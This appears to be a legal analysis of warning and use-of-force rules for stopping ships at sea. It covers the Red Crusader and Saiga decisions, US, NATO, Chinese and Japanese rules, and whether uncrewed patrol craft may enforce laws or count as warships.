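Powell had taken nearly every step of a modern warning sequence in the right order, but sinking the ship was still unlawful. The force had to help bring the ship into port, and sinking it could not do that. The cutters' crews had some excuse, since the *Wolcott* had reported that it had too few men to board and their division commander had told them on no account to let the schooner escape. The commissioners mentioned neither point in their reasoning, which is only a few sentences long.

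### The *Red Crusader*: live shots without notice

On the night of 29 May 1961 the Danish fishery inspection ship *Niels Ebbesen* arrested the Scottish trawler *Red Crusader* off the Faroe Islands for crossing a fishing limit. A Danish lieutenant and a corporal went aboard, and the trawler set off behind the Danish ship towards Thorshavn. A few hours later the skipper changed his mind, locked up the two Danes and fled.

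According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Red Crusader Incident*, the Danish captain first fired shots that he did not aim to hit, then gave a warning and an order to stop by loud-hailer, and then fired at the trawler itself and damaged it. The commission of inquiry reported in March 1962 that the trawler had been inside the limit for 14 minutes with its fishing gear not stowed, though nobody had proved that it was fishing. The commission found that neither the escape, nor locking up the Danes, nor the refusal to stop justified "such violent action", and that the captain should have tried other means first.

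Hansard (1962), the record of the British Parliament, reports that the commission found the captain had exceeded the legitimate use of force on two counts, "the firing without warning of solid gun-shot" and creating danger to life aboard the trawler. The first count seems at odds with the use of the loud-hailer, but it makes sense if the commission meant the opening shots, which the captain fired without notice, using live ammunition but intending to miss. On that reading, a live warning shot needs its own warning. A crew that doesn't know a shot is coming cannot take cover, and a gunner on a moving deck may hit the vessel by accident.

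The inquiry was set up to establish facts, so its views on force carry less weight than a court judgment. According to Hansard, Britain accepted the findings as final, and a British minister told the Commons that Denmark had no plans at present to change its instructions to inspection ships, which allowed live rounds "as an ultimate sanction".

That position was compatible with the report, because the commission had objected to how this captain fired, not to live rounds as such. The two governments later settled the matter by waiving all claims, as Hansard also records, so no court tested the findings.

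### The *Saiga*: the sequence in a judgment

The *Saiga*, a tanker flagged in Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, sold gas oil to fishing boats off West Africa. Guinea treated these sales as smuggling under customs laws that it applied up to 250 kilometres from its coast. On 28 October 1997, Guinean officers in a patrol boat caught up with the tanker beyond the southern edge of Guinea's exclusive economic zone, fired on it, boarded it and arrested it.

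In ITLOS's *The M/V "SAIGA" (No. 2) Case* (1999), the judges held that Guinea had no power to apply its customs laws that far from shore, so the arrest was unlawful however the officers carried it out. They then ruled separately, by 18 votes to 2, that the force was excessive.

The tanker was almost fully laden, sat low in the water and could do 10 knots at most, so the officers could have boarded it without much difficulty. Instead they fired live ammunition at it from a fast-moving patrol boat. Guinea said they had fired only as a last resort, after radio orders, a siren and a flashing blue light. It also claimed that the tanker had tried to sink the patrol boat, but at the hearing it said instead that the tanker's wake had put the boat in danger. The judges found that the officers had given none of the signals and warnings that international law requires, and that there was no excuse for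 this "whatever the circumstances".

The crew did not resist the boarding, but the officers fired indiscriminately on deck and shot at the engine to stop it, wrecking equipment in the engine and radio rooms. They severely injured the second officer, Sergey Klyuyev, and a painter, Djibril Niasse. The Tribunal ordered Guinea to pay $2,123,357 plus interest. That included $875,256 for the gas oil and $25,000 for Niasse's injuries, suffering and disability.

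These officers were already on board and facing no resistance, so they had no need to shoot at the engine. The finding about the engine therefore does not rule out disabling fire in general.

As the convention is silent on force, the judges took their standard from general international law. A patrol must avoid force as far as possible and, where force is unavoidable, must not go beyond what is reasonable and necessary. In paragraph 156 they described the normal practice for stopping a ship, which can be set out as a procedure:

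1. The patrol gives a signal to stop that the ship can see or hear, using internationally recognised signals.
2. If the ship carries on, the patrol may take "a variety of actions", which can include shots across the bow.
3. If the appropriate actions fail, the patrol warns the ship that it is about to use force.
4. The patrol may then use force as a last resort, making every effort not to endanger life.

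The warning of force is separate from the first signal, because a siren signals a crew to stop but does not warn them that the next round will hit them. The judges also treated shots across the bow as a step before "force", which fits the US Navy's view that a warning shot is only a signal.

The Tribunal cited the *I'm Alone* and the *Red Crusader* in support of this practice, but those decisions support only parts of it. The *Red Crusader* inquiry objected to the lack of a warning, but the *I'm Alone* commissioners wrote nothing about signals or the order of steps. Much of the detail therefore rests on the Tribunal's own description of what patrols normally do.

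### The separate signal for hot pursuit

A patrol also has a separate reason to signal if it wants to pursue a ship beyond its state's waters. Under Article 111(4) of UNCLOS, hot pursuit can begin only after a "visual or auditory signal" given within the other ship's sight or hearing. The patrol must also have satisfied itself, by whatever practicable means it has, that the ship is inside the relevant zone. It must then continue the pursuit without interruption, and end it if the ship enters the territorial sea of the ship's own state or a third state.

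These conditions are cumulative, and Guinea failed several of them. It offered two starting points for its pursuit. On 27 October its authorities had no more than a suspicion, were in no position to signal, and had recalled the patrol boat they had sent out, which would have interrupted any pursuit. On 28 October, Guinea claimed, a larger patrol boat radioed orders to stop at about 4 a.m., and the smaller one used its siren and blue light when it came within range. The tanker's master, who was on the bridge, and Niasse, who was on deck, both denied that anyone had given such signals. The judges added that signals given when Guinea claimed would not have come at the start of the pursuit anyway. (How a patrol can prove that it signalled is a matter for a later section.)

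The duty to signal before pursuit is separate from the duty to signal before using force, and one can apply without the other. In the opening case, with the boat ten miles out, the coast guard can stop it without relying on hot pursuit, but must still signal and warn before using force. If the boat runs for the high seas, the coast guard may follow only if it signalled in time. If an uncrewed craft shadows a suspect without signalling in order to gather evidence, the coast guard could lose the right to chase the suspect. Even a timely signal that allows pursuit does not by itself give the patrol a right to shoot. If the pursuit turns out to be unjustified, Article 111(8) requires compensation for a ship stopped outside the territorial sea.

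The arbitrators in *Arctic Sunrise* (2015), a case the Netherlands brought over Russia's seizure of a Greenpeace ship, accepted an order to stop sent by VHF radio as an "auditory signal", although they found that Russia had interrupted its pursuit. That helps when the remote operator of an uncrewed craft makes first contact from over the horizon. But a small boat may have its radio off, so the craft should repeat the order with siren and lights once it is close enough, and before the boat leaves the zone.

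### The same standard in treaties and later cases

The *Saiga* judges found support in Article 22(1)(f) of the 1995 Fish Stocks Agreement, which covers inspections of fishing vessels on the high seas. Inspectors may use force only when they need it for their own safety or when someone obstructs their duties, and only as much as the circumstances reasonably require. Article 8 *bis* of the 2005 Protocol to the SUA Convention, a treaty against terrorism and other violence at sea, has a very similar clause on boarding suspect ships. It adds the safety of people on board as a ground for force and limits force to the minimum necessary and reasonable.

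Both clauses limit when officers may use force and how much, but neither sets out an order of steps, so a drafter still has to take the sequence from *Saiga*. They also assume that officers are present and at risk. An uncrewed craft has no inspectors of its own to protect, so unless a boarding team is nearby, its operator will usually have to justify force by citing obstruction, which is a weaker reason for endangering anyone's life.

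The UN Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms, which a UN congress adopted in 1990 for police forces generally, are not binding but are more detailed. Officers should identify themselves, clearly warn that they intend to fire and allow enough time for people to respond. They may omit the warning if it would put them unduly at risk, create a risk of death or serious harm to others, or be clearly inappropriate or pointless. The principles also restrict firing at people to cases such as an imminent threat of death or serious injury, a test that a smuggler's refusal to stop does not meet.

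Later tribunals have followed the *Saiga* standard, and the arbitrators in *Guyana v. Suriname* drew on it for their own formula. ITLOS applied it again in *M/V Virginia G* (2014), after armed officers from Guinea-Bissau boarded a Panamanian tanker that had been refuelling fishing boats. Panama alleged excessive force, but the Tribunal rejected the claim, so an armed boarding is not excessive in itself.

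Heidar (2026), in *The Law of the Sea and the International Regulation of Shipping*, noted that the International Court of Justice now gives "great weight" to the Tribunal's reading of UNCLOS. As the Tribunal's president, Heidar has an interest in its standing, but the quoted words are the Court's. The Court's position supports the ruling on hot pursuit more than the ruling on force, because the judges took the limits on force from sources outside the convention.

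### Which steps a patrol may leave out

Paragraph 156 suggests that some steps are more binding than others. The judges wrote that a warning "must" come before force, but that other actions "may" be taken earlier, and they gave shots across the bow only as an example. A patrol can therefore choose among the middle steps, but it has much less freedom to drop the first signal or the final warning.

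The judges stated no exception for cases where a warning is impossible. This is weak evidence that none exists, because nothing prevented the Guinean officers from warning a tanker moving at 10 knots. Rules for force on land usually include such an exception. In *McCann and Others v. the United Kingdom*, a 1995 case about the shooting of three IRA members in Gibraltar, the soldiers' instructions let them fire without warning if a warning or delay could lead to death or injury, or if a warning was "clearly impracticable". The European Court of Human Rights accepted that the soldiers honestly believed they had to shoot, but still found that the authorities had breached the right to life in how they planned and controlled the operation.

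By the same reasoning, if planners station an uncrewed craft so close to the tankers that it has only seconds to act, they will struggle to justify not warning by citing the lack of time. The exception also covers only danger to life, so it does not apply merely because a suspect may escape with a cargo of cigarettes.

Warning shots are easier to justify leaving out than a spoken or signalled warning. Firing them where a stray round could hit a tanker or another boat would conflict with the duty to make every effort not to endanger life. A patrol can use a siren, lights or a non-lethal device instead, but it must still give the spoken or signalled warning before any disabling fire.

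"Last resort" could mean that force comes last in time, or that it is the option a patrol should least prefer. The cases fit the second meaning better. Powell used force last in time and still acted unlawfully, while the Guinean officers never tried an easier option that they had. The Basic Principles also support this reading, since they allow force where other means have failed or hold no promise of working. A patrol therefore need not try steps that are bound to fail. However, software that unlocked the gun after a set number of ignored warnings would repeat the *Dexter*'s mistake.

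It is harder to say whether letting the ship go counts as one of the other means. Hector Hughes, a British MP, argued in Hansard that the Danes had known the *Red Crusader*'s name and home port throughout, and should have gone to court instead of giving chase. If that argument always held, a patrol could almost never fire at a ship it had identified. The decisions do not go that far, and the *I'm Alone* commissioners accepted that a patrol may use reasonable force to seize a ship. But the argument is somewhat persuasive where the offence is minor and the owner is easy to find. If an uncrewed craft has recorded a boat's name and registration, its operator has a good reason not to shoot.

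## What national rules of engagement and coast guard laws say

The limits in *Saiga* bind states, but the person watching a fleeing boat will have learned national rules. These rules can be stricter than international law, but following them does not excuse a breach of it.

Anyone drafting rules for an uncrewed craft has to find four things in the national rule: the trigger, meaning the fact that must exist before anyone may use force; the order of the steps; who may authorise each step; and when the patrol may skip one. Few national rules list all four together, and several omit one.

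### The US Coast Guard's warning gun

The American statute on stopping ships, section 526 of the U.S. Code's *Title 14—Coast Guard*, applies to any vessel "liable to seizure or examination" that fails to stop when ordered to, or when pursued by an authorised vessel showing its ensign or other insignia. Failure to stop is sufficient, even if nobody is in danger.

The patrol must then fire a gun as a warning signal, after which it may fire "at or into" the vessel. The decision belongs to "the individual in command or in charge", whom the statute indemnifies against penalties and damages. That person may omit the warning gun only after determining that firing it would unreasonably endanger people or property nearby. The gun was compulsory in every case until Congress added this exception in 2004. The statute makes no exception for lack of time, but a crew under attack from a boat would rely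 on self-defence instead.

The statute does not require a spoken warning. A crew that skipped the warning shot beside a crowded anchorage could therefore comply with section 526 without warning anybody, but would not meet the standard in *Saiga*. The drafter should add a warning by radio or loudspeaker that shots will follow. The statute also does not limit the shots to the engine, so that limit has to come from service policy or international law.

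In 2025, a U.S. Coast Guard policy let coxswains decide on force without a flag officer's permission. The change seems less radical given this text, in which Congress had already given that power to the person in charge of the boat. The Coast Guard itself had added the requirement for a flag officer's approval.

Any Coast Guard vessel may use the power. A Navy surface ship may use it if at least one Coast Guard member is assigned to the ship. Any other government vessel may use it only if the vessel is under the Coast Guard's tactical control and at least one Coast Guard member is conducting a Coast Guard mission "on the vessel". Read literally, that phrase excludes a borrowed vessel with nobody aboard. Older documents cite the provision as section 637, its number until 2018.

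### The standing rules for US forces

The armed forces' general rules are in CJCSI 3121.01B, an instruction from the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff dated 13 June 2005. Much of it is secret, but the Department of Defense (2023) released a censored copy after a freedom-of-information request. The censors removed most of the maritime detail, including the examples of hostile behaviour at sea and the measures for intercepting ships.

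The 2005 text may still be in force. In 2020, *Rules of Engagement*, a chapter of the US Army's handbook for operational lawyers, described it as the most current version, and the Pentagon released it in 2023. A secret version could have replaced it, so a drafter with access should first check which edition is current.

The instruction contains two sets of rules. The standing rules of engagement (SROE) cover military operations outside US territory and territorial seas, and the defence of the homeland by air and sea. The standing rules for the use of force (SRUF) cover help to civil authorities and routine duties at home, as well as security work on military bases anywhere. A Navy operation to intercept ships inside US territorial waters comes under the SROE, so location alone does not determine which rules apply.

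In both halves, unit commanders "always retain the inherent right and obligation" to defend their units once someone commits a hostile act or shows hostile intent. A hostile act means any use of force, including an attack, against the United States, its forces, or people and property that it has designated for protection. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent force against any of these. Any level of command can decide that force is imminent, and "imminent does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous".

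Both definitions also cover force, or the threat of it, that would impede US forces in their mission or duties. Protesters who threaten to foul an uncrewed patrol craft's propeller with a net endanger nobody, but on a literal reading they have shown hostile intent, and self-defence allows "all necessary means available". Only the proportionality rule would then protect them from being shot.

The censored list of indicators would be of limited use to someone hoping to program it, because the instruction warns commanders that no list of actions will define hostile intent in every case. It tells them to use judgement, intelligence and knowledge of the political situation. Its rules for air operations are more helpful. Before firing at an aircraft, commanders have to consider whether its crew might be lost or in distress, and whether the object is uncrewed or derelict. These questions are also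 appropriate when the target is a silent boat at night.

US forces acting in self-defence "should" give a warning and a chance to withdraw where time and circumstances allow, and this is the only step before force. *Rules of Engagement* treats the warning as optional and tells Army lawyers that "de-escalation is not required". That fits the word "should", but it is risky advice for a vessel. If a warning would have turned the boat away, the shot was not necessary under the international law of self-defence. An uncrewed craft's rules should make the warning compulsory whenever there is time for one.

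The SROE's definition of necessity does not fill this gap, because it treats force as necessary whenever a hostile act occurs or a force shows hostile intent. This repeats the trigger for using force and does not require that milder measures be inadequate. The proportionality rule is more restrictive. Force may exceed the attack in intensity, but not what a decisive response requires, and it must end when the threat ends.

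The drafter also has to check whom the craft may defend. Unit self-defence extends to other US forces nearby, but only the President or the Secretary of Defense may authorise US forces to defend foreign citizens and their property. An American craft guarding foreign tankers abroad would need that permission before it left port. Within the Defense Department, only the Secretary may approve an operation to intercept shipping, so a local commander cannot send an uncrewed craft to stop merchant ships without that approval.

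Once the proper authority has declared a force hostile, US units may attack it without waiting for hostile behaviour. This is the most dangerous rule in the document for software to apply, because it removes the warning sequence for everything the craft classifies as belonging to that force.

The SROE let a commander use any lawful weapon or tactic that has not been restricted, whereas the SRUF require the Secretary's permission for any weapon or tactic they do not approve. The SRUF allow deadly force only when lesser means have failed or cannot reasonably be used. The usual ground is an imminent threat of death or serious injury, but the rules also allow deadly force to prevent the theft of items such as portable missiles and explosives.

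The released text deals with uncrewed aircraft only as possible targets. The US directive on autonomous weapons, discussed in a later section, adds the requirements for machines that fire weapons.

### The Navy's 2007 message on warning shots

As an exception, the SRUF allows sailors to fire warning shots to protect Navy vessels in US waters, but only under certain conditions. They must fire over water to warn an approaching vessel, with a clear line of fire, and use a rifle or crew-served weapon. They must hold a certificate from an approved training programme and act under the direction of a competent authority. There must also be no other reasonable way to determine the approaching vessel's intent without increasing the danger to the ship.

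In September 2007 the Navy sent its units a message on using warning shots. Integrated Publishing's *Master At Arms*, an online copy of a Navy training manual, describes the message. Sailors on watch had few ways to warn a boat away, chiefly the ship's whistle, flares, bullhorns and the radio, and the message added warning shots. Under the message, a correctly fired warning shot is not deadly force. It is the last option before deadly force, but the crew need not fire one before shooting to stop a small-boat attack.

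Under section 526, the Coast Guard fires a warning shot to tell a ship to stop. The Navy also fires to learn what a boat intends, because ignoring the shot is "usually a clear indication of hostile intent", according to guidance reproduced by Integrated Publishing. A boat that ignores the Coast Guard's shot may have its engine disabled, while ignoring the Navy's may get its crew killed. An operator ashore therefore needs to know which kind of shot the craft has fired. Ignoring the Navy's shot only "usually" shows hostile intent, which is too weak a basis for an automatic next step.

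The conditions were also written for sailors who handle the guns themselves. A remote operator can earn a certificate, but someone has to decide whether a remotely operated machine gun counts as "crew-served" when its crew is ashore.

### Requesting, granting and withholding numbered rules

Commanders work from mission rules for anything beyond self-defence. The United States and NATO both assemble these rules from numbered lists. Sending a rule's number saves time and avoids paraphrase, because every ship that receives it looks up the same wording.

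In the US system, a measure's number determines who must approve it. Measures 001 to 099 need approval from the Secretary of Defense, and measures 100 to 199 need approval from the combatant commander, who runs US forces in a region. Subordinate commanders may use higher-numbered measures unless someone above them withholds that authority. According to *Rules of Engagement*, measures at the Secretary's and combatant commander's levels generally permit something otherwise restricted, while the rest only restrict. A subordinate may tighten a rule the Secretary has approved but must report the change.

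The Department of Defense release includes sample messages about an invented border conflict between two countries, Purple and Yellow. In the first, the regional command orders its forces to stay neutral and applies measure 257, which keeps them 50 nautical miles from both coasts. Later the fighting stops, but forces from a third country, Orange, seem likely to restart it. A second message cancels measure 257 and adds measure 249, to keep Orange's forces in sight, and measure 288, to warn off intruders. For both tasks, it allows "all means short of armed force".

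That message would work almost unchanged for an uncrewed patrol. It authorises the warning, limits what may follow, cancels the old rule by number and lists the measures that remain in force. In another sample, a task force plagued by crime requests measure 110, riot control agents including pepper spray, and gives its reasons. It cannot use the measure until the request is approved. Each message has a serial number, and staff must make sure that the whole force is using the latest one, which is difficult when a craft at sea has a poor link.

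NATO's procedure, set out in MC 362/1, is more centralised. The commander requests particular rules. The North Atlantic Council, where the member governments sit, authorises all, some or none of them, and the commander then passes them down in an implementation message. Each level can hold back part of what it has received but cannot add to it. Beyond self-defence, a NATO force generally needs a rule in effect before it may act, whereas a US commander under the SROE generally needs no rule unless someone has imposed a restriction. A NATO vessel should therefore treat disabling fire as forbidden if the Council has granted no rule on it.

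States outside NATO can use a public model, the *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009), which draws on British, Canadian, Australian and American military experience. It lists rules by subject, with alternatives that prohibit or permit an action and blanks for details such as the area or the type of ship. The handbook has no legal force, and a rule in it authorises no action until a government or commander issues it.

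*Rules of Engagement* suggests that legal and political advisers in multinational exercises go through the handbook rule by rule and make a matrix of what each country's forces may do. The matrix would show where one partner's ship could fire and another's could not. Partners that share an uncrewed craft would need such a matrix before agreeing whose operator takes over at the end of a shift.

### Whether self-defence has absorbed mission decisions

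A unit commander can act in self-defence on their own authority, but a mission rule may have to come from the Secretary of Defense. Corn (2016), then a US Army colonel and the senior lawyer at US Cyber Command, argued in *Should the Best Offense Ever Be a Good Defense?* that the SROE treated too much as self-defence.

The drafters wrote the self-defence rules for Cold War naval forces and based them on the law governing when a state may go to war. The phrase "inherent right" comes from Article 51 of the UN Charter. Corn thinks that applying it to individuals and small units has persuaded many service members that they have a natural right to protect themselves that overrides any order to hold fire. But service members on a mission act for the state and have only the authority that the state can lawfully give them. As US officials broadened their definition of an imminent attack on the nation,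 the threshold for a platoon to act in self-defence also fell. He argues that, as a result, decisions to attack began to pass as self-defence in Iraq and Afghanistan.

Corn's main example is Michael Behenna, an Army lieutenant who shot and killed a detainee in Iraq during an unauthorised interrogation at gunpoint. Behenna said the man had thrown concrete at him and lunged for the pistol. The military's highest court held that Behenna had lost any right of self-defence by unlawfully threatening the detainee. Thirty-seven retired generals and admirals asked the Supreme Court to review the conviction, arguing that nobody in a combat zone should automatically lose that right because their conduct was unauthorised. Corn took their brief as evidence of how far the misunderstanding had spread.

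The main argument for the present wording is that it helps prevent hesitation. The instruction requires rules that leave troops in no doubt about whether and how to use force, because a sailor who stops to work out which body of law applies may die. *Rules of Engagement* adds that the SROE already separate self-defence from the mission, and that limits on the mission never reduce a commander's duty to defend the unit. But the same chapter says this distinction "is not always clear", which is much of Corn's complaint.

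NATO, by contrast, lets its forces act in self-defense only against an attack or an imminent attack. They may use force against hostile intent that falls short of an imminent attack only if the Council has granted a mission rule for it. For alliance operations, NATO governments, including the American one, have therefore accepted a division between self-defense and mission rules close to the one Corn wants.

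Corn concedes that an attack on a Navy ship can reasonably count as an attack on the nation, partly because it takes so much force to affect a ship. It takes very little to affect a 16-foot craft with nobody aboard. The hesitation argument is also weaker for such a craft, since a remote operator who pauses is not risking his own life. Corn's position is therefore more persuasive for uncrewed vessels. Their self-defence rule should cover only threats to people, and a mission rule with a named authoriser should cover interference with the craft or its patrol.

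### China's Coast Guard Law

China's coast guard law took effect on 1 February 2021. The country's coast guard is part of the People's Armed Police and answers to the Central Military Commission, which also commands the navy.

Article 18 of China's coast guard law requires officers who want to inspect a ship to give it a clear instruction to stop. Article 46 lets them use police equipment and other tools to force it to stop, which would cover the water cannon described in a later section. If a warning has failed, Article 47 allows hand-held weapons in two situations. The first is when officers have evidence that a ship is carrying suspects, or illegal cargo such as weapons or drugs, and it refuses to stop. The second is when a foreign ship working illegally in waters under China's jurisdiction, for instance by fishing, refuses to stop or be boarded, and other measures are not enough.

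Article 48 limits the use of weapons mounted on ships or aircraft to counter-terrorism, serious violence at sea, and attacks on the coast guard's own ships or aircraft. As an exception, Article 49 allows officers to fire without warning if there is no time for one or if giving one could lead to more serious harm. Article 50 requires officers to keep force within necessary limits and try to avoid unnecessary casualties. None of these articles requires approval to fire from an officer of a particular rank.

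The provisions described so far resemble those in other countries' laws, and the exception in Article 49 is close to the one in the UN's Basic Principles. Critics object mainly to where China's law applies and to whom. The final text does not define the waters under China's jurisdiction, though an earlier draft did. Article 22 allows "all necessary measures", including weapons, when foreigners infringe China's sovereignty, sovereign rights or jurisdiction at sea, or are about to. Article 21 allows officers to expel or tow away foreign warships and government ships that break Chinese law, refuse to leave and pose a serious threat.

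The Philippines protested within days, and its foreign secretary called the law a threat of war against any country that defied it. The US State Department objected that the wording tied armed force to China's claims in disputed waters. China's foreign ministry replied that the law was normal domestic legislation, in line with international practice. The law's defenders add that other coast guards may also fire on ships, and that the rest of the law limits force under Article 22.

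That defence is reasonable on how officers may use weapons, but it does not justify where China claims the power to use them. In 2016 an arbitral tribunal rejected China's claim to historic rights over resources across most of the South China Sea, though China does not accept the award. A Filipino crew fishing lawfully in its own country's zone could therefore meet the condition in Article 47 just by refusing to stop. As in *Saiga*, repeated warnings would not give the coast guard the power to enforce the law there. The towing provision is also hard to reconcile with a warship's immunity.

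Chinese officers would still follow the law's articles. A state that sends an uncrewed craft into these waters should expect them to treat it as a trespasser and write its own rules accordingly.

### Japan's 2001 amendment

Japan's law is much narrower because of an incident in March 1999, when two suspected North Korean spy boats disguised as fishing vessels fled from the Noto Peninsula. Japanese ships fired warning shots, but the boats got away. Article 20 of the Japan Coast Guard Law applies the police rules on weapons, which forbid officers to injure anyone except in cases such as self-defence or the arrest of someone suspected of a serious crime. The coast guard could not be sure that a shot into the hull would miss the crew.

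In November 2001 the Diet, Japan's parliament, added a second paragraph to Article 20. Officers may now fire to stop a ship even if the shots might hurt people, provided that it has ignored an order to stop and continues to resist or flee, and that they have good reason to believe nothing else will stop it. The head of the coast guard must also find that four conditions hold:

1. A foreign ship is in Japan's internal waters or territorial sea, and its passage is not innocent. Warships and government ships on non-commercial service are excluded.
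2. It will probably do the same again if nobody stops it.
3. Officers cannot rule out that it is preparing for a serious violent crime in Japan.
4. Without stopping and boarding it, they could not prevent such a crime in future.

Under the amendment, officials in Tokyo make the factual finding and officers at the scene decide whether to fire, which is nearly the reverse of the American arrangement. This suits a remotely operated craft fairly well, because headquarters can see the same video as the operator. But it depends on the communications link, and the provision has no exception for a finding that arrives late.

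Weeks later, on 22 December 2001, the coast guard chased another suspected North Korean boat, this time in the exclusive economic zone, where the new paragraph did not apply. Acting under the older police rules, officers fired warning shots and then fired into the hull. The crew later fired back, and the boat sank with everyone aboard.

The exclusion of government ships became important after China passed its law. In February 2021 Japanese officials told a governing-party meeting that the coast guard might fire on a foreign government vessel trying to land people on the Senkaku Islands, which China also claims. They relied on the older police rules, treating a forced landing as a possible violent crime. Neither country's law therefore guarantees that an uncrewed government vessel will not be fired on.

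### The rules compared

| Rule | Trigger | Order of steps | Who may authorise | When steps may be skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Coast Guard, 14 U.S.C. 526 | A ship liable to seizure or examination does not stop | Order or pursuit with insignia showing, warning gun, fire at or into the ship | The individual in command or in charge | Warning gun only, if it would unreasonably endanger people or property nearby |
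| US forces, SROE | Hostile act or hostile intent | Warning and chance to withdraw, then necessary force | Unit commander for the unit and nearby US forces; President or Secretary of Defense for designated foreigners | When time or circumstances do not permit a warning, or against a declared hostile force |
| US forces, SRUF | Usually an imminent threat of death or serious injury | Warning, lesser means, deadly force; warning shots only to protect Navy vessels | Unit commander for self-defence; Secretary of Defense for weapons or tactics not already approved | When there is no time to warn, or lesser means cannot reasonably be used |
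| NATO | Attack or imminent attack; otherwise whatever the granted rule specifies | As the granted rules specify | North Atlantic Council, then commanders | As the granted rules specify; self-defence remains available |
| China, Coast Guard Law | Refusal to stop in the cases in Article 47; terrorism, serious violence or attack for mounted weapons | Order to stop, police equipment, warning, weapons | Officers at the scene; the weapons articles name no approving rank | No time to warn, or a warning could cause more serious harm (Article 49) |
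| Japan, Article 20(2) | A foreign ship in territorial or internal waters defies an order to stop, and four further conditions hold | Order to stop, other means, fire to stop the ship | Head of the coast guard makes the finding; officers fire | Other means, if officers reasonably believe they would not work; never the order or the finding |

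## Whether an uncrewed vessel may stop ships and defend itself

National rules on stopping ships mostly assume that someone on the spot is in charge, and they relax the duty to warn when waiting could lead to deaths. An uncrewed patrol craft has nobody aboard who could give the order or be killed. Whoever drafts the rules for such a craft has to know whether a ship's master would be legally bound to obey its hail before writing one. They also have to decide what the craft may do if the ship's crew try to tow it away with a rope.

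### Who may order a ship to stop

A coastal state is sovereign in its territorial sea, and UNCLOS leaves it to national law to decide what kind of vessel must deliver an order to stop there. In the opening case, ten miles out, a coast guard officer ashore gives the order through the craft's loudspeaker. The boat's crew must obey if national law gives that officer the power, but it may not. For example, a US statute requires a Coast Guard member "on the vessel" when the service borrows another agency's craft.

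The craft's status starts to matter when the boat flees towards the high seas. UNCLOS limits which ships may carry out hot pursuit, seize pirate ships or enforce pollution rules against foreign vessels. The same limit applies to the right of visit, which allows a patrol to board a foreign ship on the high seas if it reasonably suspects piracy, slave trading or a lack of nationality, among other grounds. Warships may exercise all of these powers, as may other ships that are "clearly marked and identifiable as being on government service" and authorised for the task.

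An uncrewed craft can more easily qualify as an authorised government ship than as a warship, because only warships must meet Article 29's requirements of a commissioned commander and a crew under military discipline. Schmitt and Goddard (2017), in *International law and the military use of unmanned maritime systems*, saw no inherent reason why a government could not authorise a marked uncrewed craft to visit and pursue ships. A coast guard can therefore avoid the argument over whether an uncrewed craft can be a warship, provided that its craft counts as a ship.

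It is not certain that an uncrewed craft is legally a ship. Article 94 of UNCLOS requires a flag state to put each ship in the charge of a qualified master and officers, with a crew suitable in number and skills for that type of ship. On a strict reading, this excludes a craft with nobody aboard, but on a looser one, the suitable number of people aboard is zero and the master works ashore. Other treaties offer little help because each defines the term for its own purpose. The pollution treaties cover almost anything that floats, since they exist to keep oil and waste out of the sea, while the collision regulations cover craft that people use, or could use, for transport on water.

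Practice in the five allied countries that Fletcher and colleagues compared (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) favours the looser reading. Britain registered 23 uncrewed craft as vessels in 2021. In a 2002 case about an uncrewed submersible, a Canadian federal court decided that a craft can be a vessel with no crew aboard. New Zealand lets owners register uncrewed ships if they obtain exemptions from the crewing and watchkeeping rules. But these five countries are too few, and too closely allied, to make customary law by themselves. Other states might resist the looser reading because, as Schmitt and Goddard explain, an uncrewed craft that counts as a ship gains the right of innocent passage through their territorial seas.

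### Whether a remote crew makes a warship

In wartime, a navy must address whether an uncrewed vessel is a warship, because only warships may exercise belligerent rights. These rights include attacking the enemy at sea and stopping neutral merchant ships to search them for contraband. An uncrewed vessel helping to enforce a blockade like the American one off Iran would need to be a warship itself or derive that status from another ship.

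The US Navy thinks that a vessel with only a remote crew can be a warship. The 2017 edition of its handbook classed uncrewed vessels only as "sovereign immune craft", which other states may not board or seize. The Lieber Institute's *New Edition of The Commander's Handbook on the Law of Naval Operations* explains that the 2022 edition lets the Chief of Naval Operations designate an uncrewed vessel as a warship if a commissioned officer commands it and a crew under military discipline mans it "by remote or other means". According to Kraska's *The 2022 Commander's Handbook on the Law of Naval Operations*, the revised text lets warships, crewed or not, search for contraband, capture enemy merchant ships and attack military targets. Kraska chairs the Naval War College centre responsible for reviewing the handbook, so his account is close to an official explanation.

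History gives the American reading some support. Kraska traces the rule that only warships may exercise these rights to the 1856 Declaration of Paris, which abolished privateering, the licensing of private ships to capture enemy merchant vessels. Governments wanted the crews of armed ships to answer to a navy. An officer who controls a craft from shore can face a court-martial for what it does, so this arrangement serves that aim about as well as having an officer on the bridge. Article 29's definition of a warship also does not expressly require the commander or crew to be aboard.

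The wording of the warship definition is less favourable to uncrewed craft. Five years before the new edition, Schmitt and Goddard thought that remote control stretched the idea of command, and that a craft with nobody aboard was not "manned by a crew" on a plain reading. They concluded that uncrewed craft could not be warships under the law at that time, although the criteria might loosen later.

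Valencia (2022), in *The US is Trying to Unilaterally Shape the International Rules*, argues that the United States is using a manual to rewrite a treaty that it has never ratified, and that calling a drone a warship does not make it one. Valencia is an adjunct scholar at China's National Institute for South China Sea Studies and does not speak for the Chinese government, but a Chinese research group published the essay, which sets out the case that Chinese critics make. Valencia also doubts that most naval drones are vessels, because they transport nothing. That argument is weak for a patrol craft, which carries a gun, sensors and other equipment, and under the collision regulations a craft need only be capable of transport to count as a vessel.

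Valencia is more persuasive in warning that other states could use the American reading against the United States. If a remote crew is enough for a US Navy vessel, it is also enough for a Chinese vessel that orders a foreign merchant ship to stop in a future war.

The handbook also allows a craft launched from a warship to take part in hostilities "as an extension of the warship", even if the craft is not itself designated a warship. Imura, writing for the Center for International Maritime Security, likewise lists "accessories to conventional warships" as a separate legal category, alongside warships and non-commercial government vessels. The German navy's manual similarly treats an uncrewed craft as immune if its operators control it from an immune ship.

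This reading is the least novel, since warships have always sent out boats to do part of their work. But it depends on the craft's connection to a crewed ship, and it is unclear how loose that connection can be. A craft that goes over the horizon for a week, or whose controls pass to a station ashore, looks less like a ship's boat.

Putting someone aboard can still leave legal questions unsettled. An article in Lawfare considers a US military vessel that carries a civilian mariner while a naval officer commands it remotely. It is unclear whether the civilian's presence would change the vessel's status, or how far the officer would be responsible for wrongdoing if the civilian could override the vessel's preset orders. The vessel's rules should therefore name one person in command at all times, including when a technician or pilot is aboard.

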